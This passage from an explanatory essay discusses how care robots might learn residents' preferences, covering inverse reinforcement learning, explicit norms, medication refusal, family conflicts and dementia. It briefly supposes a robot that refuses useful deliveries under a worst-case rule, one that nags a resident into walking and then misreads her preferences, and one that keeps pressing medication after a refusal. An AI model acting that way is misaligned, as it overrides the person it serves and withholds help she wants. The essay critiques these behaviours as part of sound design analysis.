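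The worst-case rule can also make a robot useless. The calculations so far have left out the value of the tea. Suppose the tea is worth between 4 and 12 points to the resident, and leaving it in the kitchen is worth 0. A delivery along route B is then worth between −2 and 6. A robot following the worst-case rule leaves the tea in the kitchen, although she would probably be glad to have it.

Caution also depends on which harms the designer thought of. If the designer considered only the mug, the robot will take the long way round even when it is carrying a painkiller to someone in severe pain. It seems better to set fixed limits on temperature and speed to guard against the few outcomes that nobody would accept, such as scalding someone, and to use the average reward across the possible reward functions for ordinary trade-offs between time and comfort.

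*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a robot that tries to increase the influence a person's actions have on their surroundings, without choosing a reward for that person. In a care home, it might keep the walking frame and the light switch within reach. This approach is attractive when the robot knows little about someone, but influence isn't always what the person needs. Unlocking the front door at night gives a resident with dementia more influence but may also put her in danger.

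### What the robot should serve

All of these methods assume that the robot should serve the reward that explains the person's behaviour. A scenario from the ACCOMPANY project, which developed a robot companion for older people at home, shows why this is debatable.

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, discussed four scenarios with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. In one, Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, so she ignores the robot's suggestions to get up and sends it to the kitchen for water. When the nurse asks if she is moving more, she says yes.

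There are at least four things that the robot could try to serve:

| What the robot serves | What it means | In Marie's case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed choice | What she does | She stays in her chair |
| Considered preference | What she would want after thinking it over with the facts | Perhaps to walk at times she chooses, so that her leg heals |
| Wellbeing | What is good for her | Moving more, but also comfort and time with her cat |
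| Moral and social norms | What others owe her, and what she owes them | Nobody should deny her water or spy on her |

IRL starts from the first row, and models of bias and false belief are meant to infer the second from it. Inferring the other two rows from either of these requires further assumptions, however good the model. Someone can want something that is bad for their health even after careful thought, and a norm against spying on Marie doesn't depend on how strongly she minds. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) similarly argues against treating values as static and of a single kind.

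The robot can also change the behaviour it learns from. If it nags Marie until she gives in and walks to the window every hour, it could infer in a later round of IRL that she enjoys the walks.

### The case for explicit norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise IRL as a way to guarantee ethical behaviour and argue that robots also need to represent norms explicitly. The blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) describes three problems with IRL. Some norms depend on past events, such as whether someone has already paid this month's rent. A reward learned in one setting may make no sense in another where different facts describe the state. People can't easily inspect a reward function to see what the robot has learned. The post adds that people don't always do the right thing, which is a problem for any method that learns from behaviour.

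Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the first problem with a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of consenting to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. The robot should give care only if the latest signal was consent. The state includes any signal given at the current step and whether the robot has just given care, but not whether consent given earlier still holds. After 30 demonstrations, a robot trained by IRL did the wrong thing on 30–70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

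Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to learn norms as statements in temporal logic, such as "once the patient consents, give care until the patient withdraws consent". Such a statement determines what the robot has to remember, and people can read it. The alternative is to add the standing wish to the state, but they argue that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past will matter. Including the whole past would make the problem impossible to solve.

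The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state already contains a usable memory. A robot that obeys each new signal and otherwise repeats its last action follows the norm exactly from the first signal onwards. A reward that depends on both the state and the action can produce this behaviour, but the IRL algorithm in the test could only assign one reward to each state. Because the robot's action has the same effect in every state, a reward that depends only on the state makes the same action best everywhere. The robot therefore always gives care, never gives it or has no preference, and each of these is wrong about half the time.

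The general argument still holds despite this objection. A robot that uses its last action as a memory will continue any mistake until the next signal. A robot that hands out painkillers must account for how many the resident has had that day, and the reward can't depend on that number unless the state includes it.

Norm inference needs a list of relevant facts, just as IRL needs features, and Kasenberg and colleagues say that it would take a long time to find a norm as complex as the one about consent. But many of the most important norms in care are known in advance, so a designer can write down the rules for consent and medication and use IRL to learn preferences, such as how quickly the resident likes her tea to arrive.

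### When someone refuses medication

Suppose a resident refuses a tablet. In an assistance game, her refusal is evidence about what she wants, but strong earlier evidence can outweigh it. If the robot was 95% sure that she wants to take the tablet, and a refusal is four times as likely from someone who doesn't, it is still 83% sure after she refuses. A robot that maximises the average reward might then keep urging her to take it.

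If a patient refuses a tablet, a nurse would normally respect her decision, even if the nurse expected her to regret it. A robot can do the same if a rule stops it from acting against a refusal, whatever its beliefs. It can still ask why she refused, since she may have trouble swallowing or may not recognise the tablet.

Backing off can also do harm, and how much depends on the drug. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small robot to weigh the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. AZoRobotics reports that the robot gives way when the risk is low, for example with a painkiller. With a heart drug or insulin, it would make more sense for the robot to tell a nurse, preferably under an agreement the resident made beforehand.

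Public opinion somewhat supports this restraint. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, gave people stories in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Across four experiments with 2,150 people in total, participants were less accepting of forced medication by a robot than by a human. They also preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's wishes. Whether the patient lived or died afterwards made no difference.

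In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), however, participants saw an agent who respected the patient's autonomy as warmer but less competent and trustworthy than one who decided for the patient's good. Opinions about stories can't settle what a robot should do, but they suggest that many people would resent a robot that forced treatment on them.

### A caregiver in a hurry

Suppose a caregiver buttons a resident's shirt in two minutes, when the resident could do it herself in ten. A reward learned from the caregiver would put a high value on speed and none on the resident buttoning her own shirt, because the demonstrations never show her doing it.

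The caregiver may have a good reason to hurry. In the focus groups, professional carers said they have limited time and have to share it fairly among their clients. But a robot that copies the caregiver also copies the effects of a busy schedule. One relative said that a robot could work ten hours a day without being bothered. If the robot has the time, it should probably let the resident do her own buttons.

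A resident may not want to make the effort herself when a robot could do the task. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) analysed discussions of Marie's case in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*. Some professionals described clients who ask why they should make an effort when someone else is there to do it, and expected people to treat a robot the same way. So the choice can also be between the resident's autonomy (her right to decide) and her independence (her ability to manage without help). Participants generally favoured autonomy, although Bedaf and colleagues warn that this could erode people's abilities in the long run.

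Adding the caregiver's and the resident's rewards doesn't resolve such conflicts, because the result depends on the units the designer chooses for each person's rewards. In the mug example, a resident with weights of 1 and 3 values route A at −10 and route B at −6. A hurried caregiver with weights of 5 and 0 would value them at −20 and −30. The totals are −30 for route A and −36 for route B, so the robot takes route A, as the caregiver prefers. If the robot triples the resident's values, the totals become −50 and −48, and it takes route B, as the resident prefers.

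### Whose instructions prevail

The groups that Draper and Sorell interviewed mostly looked for agreement first, but in different ways. Older people talked about compromise. Relatives relied on persuasion, and one participant suggested opening an online fishing forum in front of a lonely man "by mistake". Professionals talked about negotiation. If no agreement was possible, older people tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail, and relatives tended to accept that they might have to give in. Professionals were the least willing to concede.

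The hardest scenario involves Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He usually gets up with the robot's help, but once he lay on the floor for hours and developed an infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he doesn't want them rushing over every time.

Louis has a strong claim because it is his home and his body, but his daughters-in-law also have one because his decision takes up their time. One professional said that an alert was the least he should accept if he wanted support to stay at home. With Louis's agreement, a robot might satisfy both sides by waiting a few minutes, asking him if he is all right, and alerting the family only if he can't get up or doesn't answer.

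Many participants assumed that the user and the carers had agreed on the robot's behaviour before it arrived. One older person in the Netherlands said that whoever chooses to have the robot has to accept what it does. Yet the same groups insisted that the user should always stay in control. These views are compatible only if people can change the agreement later.

Opinions on privacy were also mixed. Some older people didn't mind the robot passing information to carers, since human carers do the same, but one participant in Birmingham found it "very Big Brother-ish" for the robot to catch Marie in a lie. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people were more positive than professional caregivers about a robot that watches for falls or signs of illness. Professionals therefore shouldn't assume that older people will object to monitoring, or that they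 will accept it.

Nursing students also supported giving users control, but doubted whether older people could exercise it. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, 475 students gave an average of 4.0 out of 5 to the statement that older people should be able to choose the robot's functions and disable others. They gave only 1.9 to the statement that older people are able to manage with the robot, and a right to disable functions is of little use to someone who can't find the setting.

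Robohub asked readers whether a care robot should obey a man recovering from a stroke who orders it to bring him junk food. In 325 responses, views depended significantly on who owned the robot. Ownership is a poor guide for care, because using it would give less control to people who can't afford their own robot.

The family caregivers interviewed in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* unanimously opposed it, and most saw it as a violation of family values. Their parents might agree, or they might prefer a robot for washing, which some interviewees in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* thought would be less stressful than help from a person. Interviewees in that study said that the older patient should decide. IRL can't help decide whether to have a robot, since the robot has to be in the home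 before it can learn anything there.

Most of this evidence consists of opinions about imagined situations. The older people in the focus groups had no cognitive decline, and many had already taken part in the project, so they may have been unusually open to robots.

### Wishes that change with dementia

The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treats θ as fixed, but people's wishes change, and sometimes people are still finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies helpers for simulated people who learn by trial and error which option suits them. A helper that assumed they already knew which option was best could do worse than no help. Someone who has just moved into a care home is in a similar position, so her choices in the first week may be a poor guide to what she will like.

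The problem is harder when the resident has dementia. Suppose she has made 500 choices over two years and asked for route B 95% of the time. After her dementia gets worse, she asks for route A on 14 days in a row. A robot that pools all her choices still estimates that she wants route B 92% of the time. A robot that updates its estimate every week, with a weight of 0.6 on the newest week as in CARESSER, estimates 15%. The robots have the same data but differ in how quickly they discount older choices, a setting that an engineer may have chosen for purely technical reasons.

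There are good reasons to follow her earlier wishes. She formed them when she understood the risk of a scald, and she may have lost that understanding but still dislike being burned. There are also good reasons to follow her present wishes, because she is the one who now has to wait for the tea, and she may really have stopped minding the mug. Her carers might know which is more likely, for example from whether she flinches when the mug comes close.

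Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give autonomy priority over the other aims of a care robot, but their framework is for older people who still have the capacity to decide. Relatives and professionals in the focus groups gave less weight to the choices of people with cognitive impairments. Applying that attitude to every decision would take away choices that a person can still make, since someone who can no longer weigh up the risks of a heart drug may still be able to choose between tea and coffee.

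How much the robot should defer to her present wishes therefore depends on what is at stake. If she suddenly prefers sweet tea, the robot can bring it, unless she has a condition such as diabetes. If she starts refusing a drug she has taken for years, someone who knows her and has the authority to decide should look into it. The change of route falls in between. The robot could tell her carers about the change and, in the meantime, let the tea cool before bringing it along route A.
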